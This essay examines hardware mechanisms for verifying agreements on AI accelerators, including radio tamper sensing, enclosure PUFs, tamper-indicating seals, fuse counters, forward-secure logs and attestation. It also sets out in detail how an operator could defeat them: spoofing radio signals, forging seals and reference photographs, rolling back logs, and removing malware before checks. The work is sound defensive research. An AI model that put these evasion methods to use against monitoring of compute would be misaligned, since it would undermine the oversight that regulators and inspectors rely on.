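Wrapping a mesh around a whole server is difficult, and technicians could not open the server without destroying the mesh. Staat and colleagues used radio instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so the received signal is a fingerprint of the contents. A monitor compares each measurement with a reference and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold.

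They tested this with a robot that lowered metal needles through holes in the lid, first into an empty box and then into a running server. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a desktop computer and added a panel of 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two settings. The table gives results at thresholds that caused no false alarms during the server and desktop tests.

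| Test | Needle | Positions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Empty box | 0.1 mm wide, 16 mm deep | Reliable detection at the 21 positions tested |
| Running server, laboratory instrument | 1 mm wide, 40 mm deep | 1 to 3 of 117 |
| Running server, radio chips costing under $5 | 1 mm wide, 40 mm deep | 9 to 27 of 117 |
| Desktop with fan on, reflectors set at random | 0.3 mm wide, 20 mm deep | About 77% of 250 |
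| Desktop with fan on, reflectors tuned | 0.3 mm wide, 20 mm deep | About 23% of 250 |

The server results are good for a machine whose processor temperature swung by more than 20°C over ten days of changing load, but they somewhat overstate how well the method works. The researchers tested only 117 of the 170 positions a needle could reach, because they left out parts of the server that the radio covered poorly. The method is also insensitive close to the walls. The researchers set the threshold using data from the same ten days, so a hotter week might have produced false alarms.

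The desktop experiment shows how much an ordinary fan can reduce sensitivity. With the fan off, the system missed about 24 per cent of needles and gave no false alarms. When the fan came on, 83 per cent of measurements from the untouched machine set off an alarm. Raising the threshold stopped them but left more than three-quarters of needles undetected. Tuning the reflectors to cancel the fan's effect returned the miss rate to its original level. The system used a narrow 20-megahertz band to avoid interfering with other radio equipment. A test with fixed reflectors and a band 7 gigahertz wide detected every needle.

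Both teams used only metal needles. Staat and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use a plastic needle, which radio waves pass through, to carry a wire less than 0.05 millimetres thick. The wire would be less than half as thick as the thinnest needle they tried.

Unlike a cut mesh track, which stays cut, the radio signal returns to its reference when someone withdraws a needle. The intrusion leaves a trace only if the monitor was running at the time and erased a key. Staat and colleagues therefore give the monitor a battery and treat any loss of power as a break-in. In *Enclosure-PUF*, a conference talk, Zenger, Holin and Steinschulte instead proposed deriving a key from the radio fingerprint, with no circuit for detecting attacks or deleting data. An operator could switch such a machine off, insert a probe and remove it, and the machine would still derive the right key.

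Staat and colleagues consider it an advantage that the owner can open the case for maintenance and then record a new reference. Under an inspection agreement, this would let an operator alter the hardware and record the altered state as normal. Only inspectors should be able to set the reference, so they would have to attend every repair.

An attacker could also send the receiver a false signal. Staat and colleagues assumed that nobody could predict how a given intrusion would change the signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues doubt this, because an attacker could build a copy of the machine, measure the effect there and transmit a signal that cancels it. When they simulated this attack from their measurements, it hid most of the needle's effect. Their defence is to change the reflectors at random and keep the settings secret, so that the attacker does not know which signal to send. With this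 defence and a bandwidth of 320 megahertz, fewer than 10 per cent of intrusions escaped detection. A state could certainly afford the copy, but the settings would stay secret only if nobody could read them from the controller.

### Copying the key instead of the enclosure

Some physical unclonable functions (PUFs) can be cloned. An SRAM PUF derives its key from the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in a chip's memory when the chip is switched on. In 2013, Helfmeier and colleagues read this pattern from one chip and used a focused ion beam to alter a second chip until it produced the same pattern.

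That attack is harder against an enclosure PUF. Reading the pattern required access to the silicon, which the enclosure is meant to prevent, and a copied cover would have to reproduce many capacitances accurately. But an operator that can get the key does not need to copy the cover.

Petrie and Aarne point out that a PUF protects a secret only until the device uses it. The derived key then travels along wires and sits in registers (small stores inside the processor), where a fine probe or a laser might read it. An operator that extracted the secrets this way could discard the cover and keep signing with its copy. Only inspecting the hardware would reveal that the cover was missing or damaged.

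A PUF that can generate many different keys would let the device avoid exposing the same key twice, but Petrie and Aarne find this insufficient because data encrypted with a particular key needs that same key every time the device reads it. They also suggest arranging the enclosure so that no probe or laser can reach the registers without first destroying the PUF. This is a better defence, since the attacker would lose the key before getting close enough to read it. The enclosure would also have to cover the back of the silicon, which is where an accelerator's heat comes out.

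### Disabling the chip

A chip that has lost its signing key can still multiply numbers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes key erasure the standard response to tampering and permanent disablement an option. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator:

- Capacitors store charge during normal operation and release it into critical circuits at a voltage they cannot survive. Manufacturers could add them without redesigning the chip.
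- Antifuses are tiny links that start open and close permanently under high voltage. Thousands or millions of them, spread through the chip, would stop it working, but they have to be part of the original design.
- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot when ignited, could destroy components from the chip's surface. It is the most experimental of the three and adds safety risks in manufacturing.

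A milder method would encrypt the firmware with a key from the enclosure PUF, so that a chip with a broken enclosure could not start. Petrie and Aarne doubt this would stop a sophisticated opponent. The opponent would need to obtain the firmware only once to unlock all its chips, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak the firmware.

Antifuses look more durable, although *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) leaves open whether an automated ion beam could repair them quickly. As with Petrie's security blocks, the best protection would be the number of links an attacker had to repair.

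Disabling chips makes false alarms much more expensive. The 123 false alarms in each 90-day interval would destroy $5.5 million to $6.5 million worth of chips at Chinese black-market prices. An enemy or disgruntled employee who could trigger the response remotely could destroy the whole fleet. Key erasure is enough to expose a covert adversary at the next visit, so destroying the chip is worth the risk mainly against an overt adversary.

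### Getting the heat out

Bank modules are small and run fairly cool, whereas Petrie and Aarne put the heat from Nvidia's B200 accelerator at up to 1,200 watts. All of it has to leave through the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues worked out what would happen if heat from an older 700-watt chip had to pass through a solid copper wall. The temperature difference across the wall is

ΔT = P × L / (k × A)

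where P is the power, L the thickness of the wall, k its thermal conductivity and A the area of the chip. For copper 2 centimetres thick and a chip of 820 square millimetres, the difference is 42°C. If the outside of the wall is at 20°C, the chip reaches 62°C, which is acceptable. The B200 spreads its heat over roughly twice the area, so its result would be similar.

A copper wall conducts heat well but does not detect tampering. A mesh needs insulation between its tracks, and ordinary plastic conducts heat about 2,000 times worse than copper. By the same formula, a plastic layer a tenth of a millimetre thick would add more than 400°C. A mesh between the chip and its cooler would therefore need an insulator that is thinner than the usual sheets or conducts heat far better.

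The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure as well. With liquid cooling, pipes would pass through the wall, and each opening would be a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest a layer inside the pipe that lets liquid through but blocks tools. They also suggest a sealed loop of coolant within the enclosure, which would pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. The sealed loop looks safer because no coolant would cross the wall, but it takes up space and makes the chip run warmer.

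Air cooling needs much larger openings. Petrie and Aarne propose filling them with metal-coated foam that has no straight path through it, and using radio to detect any change in the foam's shape. The desktop experiment suggests that the fans would make radio detection difficult, although tuned reflectors might compensate.

Heat affects the sensors too. An accelerator's temperature changes with its workload, so its sensors have to tolerate wider swings than those in a bank module. In a PUF enclosure, the error-correcting code therefore has to correct more errors (a larger t), which means a small hole could more easily go undetected when the enclosure is cool. Published tests of meshes and radio sensing have used bare covers, ordinary servers and desktop computers, so they don't establish how small an intrusion an enclosure could detect around a chip giving off a kilowatt.

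### Chip, tray or rack

An enclosure can surround one accelerator, a tray of several or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne argue that larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need not fit closely around a particular chip and can follow standard rack dimensions. But a larger enclosure will have more hardware failures inside it, and for security nobody should open an enclosure once it is closed. If 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year, independently, the chances of a failure inside an enclosure are as follows.

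| Enclosure | Accelerators inside | Chance that at least one fails within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Single accelerator | 1 | 5% |
| Tray | 8 | 34% |
| Rack | 72 | 98% |

With single enclosures, technicians can replace a faulty unit as they do now. A sealed rack would lose about 16 of its 72 accelerators to failures in five years. The owner could install spares at the start and keep the rack running as accelerators failed. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where all chips connect through central switches. It would suit Google's accelerators less well, because they connect in a grid and one dead chip disrupts the routes between others.

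A larger enclosure is also a more valuable target, since one breach gives access to every accelerator inside, and it has more surface where an attacker might find a weak point. If opening a rack took a week but exposed 72 chips, the work would average just over two hours per chip.

Small enclosures are vulnerable in a different way because data has to travel between them over exposed cables. Without encryption, an operator could read or alter that data without tampering with the enclosures. Recent hardware makes this easier to prevent. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. The encryption protects data in transit but does not show whether someone has opened a chip's package.

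For new accelerators, a single-chip enclosure therefore looks best if designers can solve the cooling problem, because each failure or breach would affect the least hardware. For hardware already in service, enclosing a tray or rack is more realistic, because a third party could do it without redesigning the chip. Both approaches are still proposals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators among the proposed solutions, citing Happel (2026).

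Some researchers would put the security boundary around the building instead. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk by Aarne, proposes extending attestation to an entire data centre and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise relies on guards and inspection to ensure that devices are correctly installed, without close examination of the silicon. Both approaches would work with existing chips and let technicians carry out repairs. But people routinely open buildings and the racks they maintain, so inspectors cannot detect tampering there by using an enclosure that must be broken to open it. They need a seal that they can remove and replace.

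## Seals that can be opened and replaced

Technicians can open a sealed rack for repairs, and inspectors can fit a new seal afterwards. The seal only has to show later that somebody got in; it does not keep anyone out. Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, points out that a tamper-proof seal would defeat its own purpose because it would keep no evidence of attempts to open it.

By 2006, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had studied seals for about 15 years. The team defined defeating a seal as opening it and then resealing it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, without the inspector noticing. Tearing it off does not count, since the inspector would see that it was missing. Defeating a seal is the simplest case of reversible tampering. If nobody checks the seal between inspections, the operator of governed chips can leave the rack open for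 three months, as long as the seal looks right at the next inspection.

### The Los Alamos tests

The team defeated every seal it studied closely. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reported 132 successful attacks on 94 designs. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) raised the count to 289, with at least one attack for each seal. By 2006 the total was 393 attacks on 244 designs, 46 of them used for nuclear safeguards somewhere in the world. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives these figures for the fastest attack on each design.

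| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies for the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack on the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Even the most resistant design took only about half an hour to defeat. The times are for one well-practised person using simple tools. According to Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, they cover only the work at the container, so they exclude time spent practising or making a counterfeit beforehand.

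Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. On average, each extra dollar in price added 0.3 seconds to the time needed to defeat a seal. Electronic seals have more parts to attack, and Johnston found that inspectors tended to trust the electronic reader even when the seal was obviously damaged.

### How far the results depend on the inspector

An attack counted as a success if it reliably went undetected under the inspection procedure for that seal. Where possible, the team used the procedure inspectors followed in the field. Otherwise it used the manufacturer's recommendations or devised a typical procedure.

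The evidence that inspectors would have missed the attacks is uneven. Blind tests with real users or inspectors proved it for 7 per cent of the 393 attacks, and informal tests supported it for another 7 per cent. For 52 per cent, users agreed after a demonstration or briefing that the attack would work. For the remaining 34 per cent, the team had no user to ask and relied on its own judgement. The finding that every seal failed therefore rests partly on expert opinion, though from people with extensive practice.

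A more thorough inspection would have exposed many of the attacks. In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia sorted the 289 attacks known at the time by how thorough an inspection they could survive. About 15 per cent were in the top category, which means the team knew of no method, including laboratory forensics, that could detect them. They caution that such a method may exist, and that testers never know whether they have found the best attack.

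In the 2006 results, 60 per cent of the attacks had a simple and cheap countermeasure, and another 27 per cent had a feasible one. The countermeasures more often changed how people fitted and checked the seal than the seal itself. Most inspectors, for instance, had no genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking, and many companies threw used seals away carelessly, which gave counterfeiters a supply of parts.

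### Seals in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021, according to its *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology*. The seals differ mainly in whether an inspector can check them on the spot.

| Seal | What it records | Who reads it | Must it come off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Damage to the cap or wire, or a substitute seal | Staff at headquarters in Vienna | Yes |
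| Field-verifiable passive seal | Damage or a substitute seal | Inspector on site, with a special camera | No |
| Passive fibre-optic | A cut or replaced fibre loop | Inspector on site, with a camera | No |
| Electronic | A break in a light signal, usually with the time | Inspector with an electronic reader | No |

The metal cap dates from the 1960s. A wire runs through the lid or door and into a coin-sized copper and brass case that snaps shut. Before sending out a seal, staff scratch and solder a random pattern inside it, then photograph the pattern. An inspector later cuts the wire and takes the seal to Vienna, where staff open it and compare the pattern with the photograph. The materials cost about a dollar. Heidi Smartt, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told Nuclear Engineering International that the examinations take up about two staff and are "relatively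 subjective". Inspectors also get the result only after leaving the site, so they cannot immediately follow up a suspicion.

The field-verifiable seal removes that delay. Wagman explains in *Small device, big effect* that the inspector takes three reference photographs when fitting the seal and sends them to headquarters. On a later visit, the inspector takes new photographs with the same kind of device and compares them with the originals. The IAEA planned to expand the seal's use from 2023 and eventually to retire the metal cap.

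In a passive fibre-optic seal, the loop is a bundle of fibres. Light shining through it makes a pattern of spots that is different for every seal and changes if someone cuts the bundle. One model, the COBRA, costs about $100. An electronic seal sends pulses of light round its loop and registers any interruption. It can cost a few thousand dollars, which would be a noticeable expense if every chip had one but not if every rack did.

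### Seals and casings that change colour

Sandia has tried to make evidence of tampering harder to erase. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a transparent plastic disc, 3 centimetres across, filled with fragments of coloured beads. The beads contain L-DOPA, a colourless chemical that turns dark brown when it meets oxygen. Piercing the shell or pulling out the wire lets air in, and the contents turn black. The reaction is irreversible, so to hide the tampering an operator would have to replace the seal with a copy that had the same arrangement of beads.

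The prototypes survived a three-metre drop and a load of 350 pounds. The team heated or chilled some seals for up to four days, and these still blackened when the team drilled into them. Of 83 prototypes, one changed colour as soon as the team removed it from the oxygen-free box used for assembly, and four more did so when the wire was inserted. Inspectors could discard such failures when fitting the seals.

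Ageing is a bigger problem, because air seeps through the rubbery plugs around the wire, and after three or four months an untouched seal can look dark enough to suggest tampering. Inspectors visiting every 90 days would replace the seals just in time, and one postponed visit could produce false alarms across the whole fleet. Seals kept at 55°C darkened within four days, so the warm air behind a server rack might shorten their life further. White and colleagues were looking for a better plug material. A seal that reacts to oxygen would also need testing against someone who tampers with it in an oxygen-free atmosphere. Removing the oxygen is feasible around a circuit board but much harder around a rack in a data centre.

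The same chemistry can protect a whole surface. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures with Visually Obvious Tamper Response* describes a moulded casing whose inner layer changes colour when something pierces the outer one, and a coating of tiny capsules that burst and leave a stain. The coating can be brushed or sprayed onto an existing casing. Such panels would suit a rack, because a seal on the door would not show a hole in the back. The stain spreads from the hole, so it also shows where the intruder got in. Unlike an enclosure PUF, the material produces no key, and somebody has to look at it. The technology is not yet a product, and in March Sandia National Laboratories (2026) was still seeking partners to develop and sell it.

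### Patterns, photographs and records

A serial number is a poor defence against substitution because it is easy to copy. Johnston's team showed this by cutting a wire-loop seal and replacing it with another of the same type, which they had marked with the original's number. Random patterns of scratches, beads or fibres are much harder to reproduce, since even the manufacturer can't deliberately make the same pattern twice.

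The operator can also photograph any pattern that inspectors can photograph on site, and study it for the whole interval, so the seal's security depends entirely on how hard the pattern is to reproduce. The old metal cap has an advantage because its pattern is inside, where the operator cannot see it without opening the seal. A forgery also only has to match closely enough to pass the inspectors' comparison. Johnston warns that imitating a seal's superficial appearance is often enough, and much easier than true counterfeiting. Stricter matching would catch more forgeries, but it would also reject more genuine seals that have dust or scratches on them. White and colleagues recommend replacing seals periodically. If the pattern changed every 90 days, the operator would have to make a new set of forgeries each time.

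An operator may find it easier to forge the reference photograph of a seal than to copy the seal's pattern. If the operator could replace that photograph with one of a counterfeit seal, the counterfeit would match perfectly. Tampering with the device that compares the photographs would also let a counterfeit pass. Each party to an agreement should therefore keep its own signed copies of the reference photographs, as with the baseline images of circuit boards, and inspectors should never leave their cameras on the site.

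Whoever fits a seal can undermine it, for example by leaving the door slightly open. But sending inspectors to fit every seal may be impractical. Sweden expects to ship casks of spent nuclear fuel to its repository about once a day for decades, and *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) calls it an "onerous burden" for inspectors to handle every seal. A data centre that repairs its chips daily would have the same difficulty. If its operator fitted the seals, inspectors would need separate evidence, such as video, of what was in the rack when it was closed.

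### Seals that lose a secret

Ordinary seals have to preserve evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove it. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) proposes "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a secret from the start and erase it when somebody opens the container. An intact secret therefore indicates that nobody has opened it. After a break-in, the intruder has no evidence to remove and would have to recreate the secret.

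One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and calculates a new two-letter code every minute from a secret key. When its sensor detects light, it displays the time and the current code and erases the key within microseconds. The inspector opens the container, reads the display and checks that the code is right for that minute. An earlier intruder could reset the clock but would have a 1 in 169 chance of guessing the code. A four-byte secret would reduce that to about 1 in 4.3 billion. Inspectors cannot report the right code without opening the container, so the seal also reveals when they have skipped the check.

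The principle and its weaknesses are the same as for a mesh that erases a key, but the device cost $8 in parts and inspectors can reset it after each repair. A light sensor would be a bad choice for server racks, which have ventilation holes and indicator lights, but the Time Trap can monitor up to 14 additional sensors, including ones for tilt and magnetic fields. The team that broke the ordinary seals also designed these, and Johnston and Garcia themselves warn that developers who test their own products tend to find few faults, so an agreement would need somebody else to try to defeat the seals before they are used.

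### One seal per chip or one per rack

Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would probably be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. But defeating the seals takes little time. At the Los Alamos average of 1.4 minutes per seal, ten people could defeat 10,000 seals in about three working days, or 233 hours of work in total. If altering each chip takes four hours, the seals add less than 1 per cent to the work.

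A better argument for the claim is that small error rates add up over thousands of seals, as they do over thousands of restored chips. Suppose again that the mistakes are independent and that inspectors check every seal and recognise each mistake. The table compares sealing 10,000 chips individually with sealing the same chips in 139 racks of up to 72 chips each.

| | One seal per chip | One seal per rack |
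|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat all seals at 1.4 minutes each | 233 hours | 3 hours |
| Time to defeat all seals at 30 minutes each | 5,000 hours | 70 hours |
| Time to inspect all seals at 2 minutes each | 333 hours | 5 hours |
| Chance of detection if 1 in 1,000 looks wrong | Over 99.9% | 13% |
| Chance of detection if 1 in 100 looks wrong | Almost 100% | 75% |

Petrie and Aarne's claim is therefore convincing for seals on individual chips but much less convincing for seals on racks. It also depends on the attack leaving visible mistakes. If the operator uses one of the methods that no known examination can detect, having 10,000 seals instead of one doesn't make the tampering any more likely to be detected.

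Sealing racks instead of individual chips reduces false alarms. If inspectors wrongly suspect one intact seal in 1,000, chip seals produce ten false alarms per visit, while rack seals produce about one every seven visits. Repairs are the main drawback. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, about 60 per cent of racks will contain a new failure by the end of a 90-day inspection interval. The operator could leave failed chips in place until inspectors came to open the racks, which would idle about 0.6 per cent of the fleet on average. If each failure also stopped the other seven chips in its tray, the loss would be nearly 5 per cent, about the most that Petrie and Aarne think operators would tolerate under regulation.

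Inspectors could use both kinds of seal, checking every rack but opening only ten to examine the chips. If the operator had altered the whole fleet and 1 in 100 chip seals looked wrong, inspectors would detect the tampering in those ten racks more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Opening and checking the ten racks would take inspectors about 24 hours in total.

Small violations would still be hard to catch. An operator that needed only 100 chips, enough to fine-tune a model, could take 50 from each of two racks. With the same error rate, inspectors would have less than an 8 per cent chance of noticing anything, and the penalty would have to be about thirteen times the gain to deter the operator. Checking all 10,000 chip seals would raise the chance to over 60 per cent, but it would take a team of five more than eight working days.

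## Fuses, counters and logs that cannot be rolled back

A seal on the outside of a rack holds its evidence where the operator can study and tamper with it. A chip can also store evidence internally. If it permanently recorded each change to its firmware, an operator that restored the approved version before an inspection would still fail it. Ordinary memory is unsuitable because whoever controls the chip can overwrite it.

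### Fuses and counters

An electronic fuse, or eFuse, is a thin conducting link inside a chip. A strong current shifts the atoms in the link until it breaks, which turns a stored 0 into a 1. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage creates a conducting path through it. Neither change can be reversed. *Defense-in-Depth* notes that an electron microscope can tell a blown eFuse from an intact one. This makes eFuses less suitable for storing secret keys, but it would let inspectors settle a dispute about a chip by dissecting it.

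A row of fuses can also serve as a counter that only goes up. Designers blow one more fuse for each step. Ordinary binary numbers would not work, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean turning two ones back into zeros. Microchip's *Holding Registers* describes a chip with a 255-step counter for firmware versions. At one step a week, 255 fuses would last nearly five years. For one variant of the security block, Petrie allows 2,000 antifuses, enough for a licence a day over five years.

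Fuses can count days or weeks of use but not individual operations. An H100 performs about 3.5×10^19 useful operations a day. A running total of that size must be stored in rewritable memory, and fuses can at most expose an attempt to replace it with an older copy.

### Firmware that cannot go back

The most common use of such counters is rollback protection. Old firmware still carries the manufacturer's valid signature after somebody finds a flaw in it, so an operator could install the flawed version, exploit it and then reinstall the current one. Petrie and Aarne describe how a chip can prevent this by comparing the firmware's version number with a value in secure memory and rejecting anything too old. Samsung's phones store that value in fuses, so the minimum version can rise but never fall.

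AI hardware already has some of the necessary parts. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start from code in read-only memory, and this code authenticates the firmware before running it. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrading Hopper firmware from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier as "not supported". That could mean that the chip refuses the older version, or only that Nvidia offers no support for it.

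CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* is an open design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks everything else. It has 128 fuses for the firmware version and one more that switches the version check off. The alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* reserves that extra fuse for development and manufacturing. An operator that managed to blow it could run old firmware from then on, but an inspector who read the fuse would see that it was blown.

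Rollback protection has two gaps. The minimum version rises only after the operator installs an update, so an agreement would need a deadline for updates. The version check also does not stop altered firmware that carries the current version number if a voltage glitch gets it past the signature check, and detecting it requires a record of what firmware ran.

### A log with four entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and changing the data changes the value. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash is computed from the new reading and the previous hash. The example below records the percentage of its capacity that a chip used on each of four days. Its hash rule multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the new reading and keeps the last two digits, so readers can check it by hand.

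| Day | Reading | Hash | Hash if someone changes day 2 to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 95 | 55 | 82 |
| 3 | 21 | 86 | 67 |
| 4 | 19 | 77 | 20 |

Suppose the operator wants to hide the heavy use on day 2 and changes 95 to 22. The stored hash of 55 no longer matches the entry. If the operator corrects it to 82, the hash for day 3 is wrong, and correcting that makes the hash for day 4 wrong, and so on through every later entry.

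The operator can still recalculate the whole chain, since the rule is public. The result is a consistent log that ends in 20, and only someone who knows that the real log ended in 77 can tell that it is a forgery. The newest hash therefore has to be somewhere outside the chip, beyond the operator's reach. (With this toy rule, the operator could also change day 3 to 40, which brings the final hash back to 77. Nobody knows how to find such a substitute for a modern hash function such as SHA-256.)

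A hash that inspectors take away protects only the entries made before they left. If they return after 90 days, the operator could have altered any entry made in that time without the hash revealing it. Regular messages to an outside server would shorten this unprotected period. Without them, the chip has to protect the new entries with a secret.

### Destroying old keys

The obvious method is for the chip to attach an authentication code to each entry, which it calculates with a secret key. The trouble is that an intruder who obtains the key can then rewrite the entire history. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, worked out how to limit the damage. The chip uses a key k₁ for the first entry, then calculates the next key with a one-way function F and destroys the old one:

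k₂ = F(k₁), k₃ = F(k₂), and so on

An intruder who arrives after the hundredth entry finds k₁₀₁. From it they can calculate every later key but no earlier one, so the first hundred entries are safe. The verifier keeps a copy of k₁ and can recalculate all the keys.

Inspectors from a rival state could use their copy of k₁ to forge log entries and accuse the operator. Public-key signatures prevent this because inspectors need only a key that can check entries but not create them.

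Forward security protects log entries made before the key is stolen, but an operator of governed chips mostly wants to falsify later ones. If it extracts the key the day after an inspection, it can write 89 days of innocent-looking entries. The method is still useful for recording the break-in. If a sensor detects the intrusion and the chip logs it before the operator reaches the key, the operator cannot alter that entry, because the chip has already erased the key that authenticated it.

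However, the operator may be able to delete the entry. Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li (2019), in *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack*, explain that a basic forward-secure log does not reveal the loss of its newest entries. A combined code covering the whole log does reveal it, but an attacker can then crash the machine so that the missing entries look like ordinary crash damage. Such a crash would be plausible in a large cluster, where interruptions are common.

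Avizheh and colleagues consider an insider who sees the log after every entry and tries to rewind it to an earlier state. They show that no scheme can prevent this unless the machine has a small amount of memory that the insider cannot read in normal operation. Their scheme keeps two keys in that memory. One changes with every entry and the other at random intervals, which limits how far back an attacker is likely to be able to rewind the log and blame a crash.

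### When the chip makes no record

All these records depend on a circuit having power, detecting the event and recording it. In Petrie's antifuse counter, the recording step could fail. Each security block includes its count in its licence requests so that no two requests are alike. Petrie notes in a footnote that writing an antifuse depends on an external high-voltage source, which an attacker might disable. The count would then stop increasing, the block would repeat an earlier request, and the old licence would work again. Petrie also expects several blocks to share one voltage source, so disabling it could stop the counters in all of them and reduce the benefit of having thousands of blocks.

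Real products sometimes start up even when they cannot blow a fuse. The start-up software that Nvidia provides for its automotive chips checks two supply voltages and the temperature before it updates the version fuses. If any of them is unsuitable, the chip starts anyway and tries the update again at the next start. This is sensible in a car, which has to start in cold weather. A governed chip should instead blow the fuse, read it back and only then accept the licence or run the new firmware. This would leave honest operators with some idle chips whenever a power supply was faulty.

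A chip without power records nothing, so an operator can unplug one, work on it for four hours and put it back without leaving a record of the work. The chip can log its restart, and if it has a clock with its own battery, inspectors can see how long it was off, but ordinary repairs produce the same gaps. Four hours is long enough for the tampering but far too short for a training run. If the recorder stayed off while the chip did illicit work, the log would have a gap of perhaps 75 days, which would be hard to explain. The operator would do better to alter the recorder during the four hours so that it logged harmless work afterwards. Inspectors should therefore physically examine some of the chips with short gaps, even if their later readings look normal.

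An operator can also remove records by restoring an old copy of the log. A long log is likely to sit in a separate memory chip on the board, so the operator can copy its contents after an inspection, use the accelerator illicitly and then write the copy back. Every code in the restored log is genuine, so checking the codes doesn't reveal the change. To detect it, the accelerator needs its own fuse counter and must include the counter's value in each log entry. If the counter is at 31 but the last entry recorded 19, somebody has restored an old copy.

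If the counter advances only once a week, the operator could still roll the log back to the most recent advance, and could do this every week. Each log entry therefore also needs a timestamp from a clock the operator cannot set, so that erased days show up as a gap.

A restored firmware image is harder to detect because it should be identical to the approved one. Nothing in it indicates that different firmware was running the day before.

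### Malware that leaves before the check

Computer scientists have studied almost the same problem in small networked devices such as electricity meters. In remote attestation, a verifier sends the device a random challenge, and the device replies with an authentication code calculated from the challenge and its program memory. A correct reply shows that the right program is in memory at that moment, but not what was there an hour earlier. This limitation is known as the time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

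*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of meters that a verifier checks once per billing cycle. Someone could install software that reports false readings and restore the original just before the check. Unpredictable checks would not help, because the malware could erase itself when the challenge arrived. In the terms used for chips, the restoration time is shorter than the notice time.

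Checking more often is the simplest response, but *ESAU* (2026), a paper on attestation for large groups of devices, found no practical standard in earlier work for how often to check. The existing system Keylime checks every two seconds by default. *ESAU* chose an interval of 30 minutes to an hour, partly because a large network would struggle to complete an attestation within two seconds.

#### Scheduled self-measurement

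A device can check itself much more often than anyone asks it to. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes a device that measures its own memory on a schedule and stores the results until a verifier collects them. Each record consists of the time, a hash of the memory and an authentication code. The records can be kept in unprotected storage, because malware cannot forge them without the key and a missing record is evidence of tampering.

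Carpent and colleagues call their measure of such a scheme "quality of attestation". It depends mainly on T_M, the time between measurements, and T_C, the time between collections. A shorter T_M gives malware less time to enter and leave undetected between measurements, and a shorter T_C lets the verifier learn of an infection sooner. They also consider the age of the latest measurement at collection, which averages T_M/2.

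For governed chips, T_C would be the inspection interval, and T_M could be far shorter. Hourly measurements over 90 days would produce 2,160 records, or about 160 kilobytes at 72 bytes each. The condition for ruling out a complete cycle of tampering and restoration changes from T ≤ a + r to

T_M ≤ a + r

With hourly measurements, a network attack that took a day to install and another to remove would appear in the records even if inspectors came every 90 days. Without those measurements, inspectors would have to come every two days to catch it.

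If the operator could remove its program and reinstall it within seconds, it could still evade hourly measurements by doing so around each one and running the program for the rest of the hour. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals, which the device generates from its secret key and hides from other software. Suppose measurements come at random, once an hour on average, and the operator's program runs in bursts of six minutes. Each burst has about a 10 per cent chance of being caught by a measurement. The chance of completing 50 bursts, or five hours of computing, without being caught is less than 1 per cent, and a training run of several weeks would almost certainly be caught.

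The measurements should not slow an accelerator much. Carpent and colleagues measured 10 megabytes in 0.29 seconds on a one-gigahertz processor, so measuring that much chip firmware every minute would take half a per cent of that processor's time. But De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues calculate that a tiny device facing malware that needs only an eighth of a second would have to spend almost 80 per cent of its time measuring itself.

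#### Recording the last change

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed RATA, which removes the need to choose an interval. A small hardware circuit monitors the signals that write to program memory. Whenever that memory changes, the circuit records the time where no software can alter it, and the next attestation includes that time. The verifier compares it with the time of the last authorised update. If the recorded time is later, somebody has tampered with the memory, even if the program is now correct.

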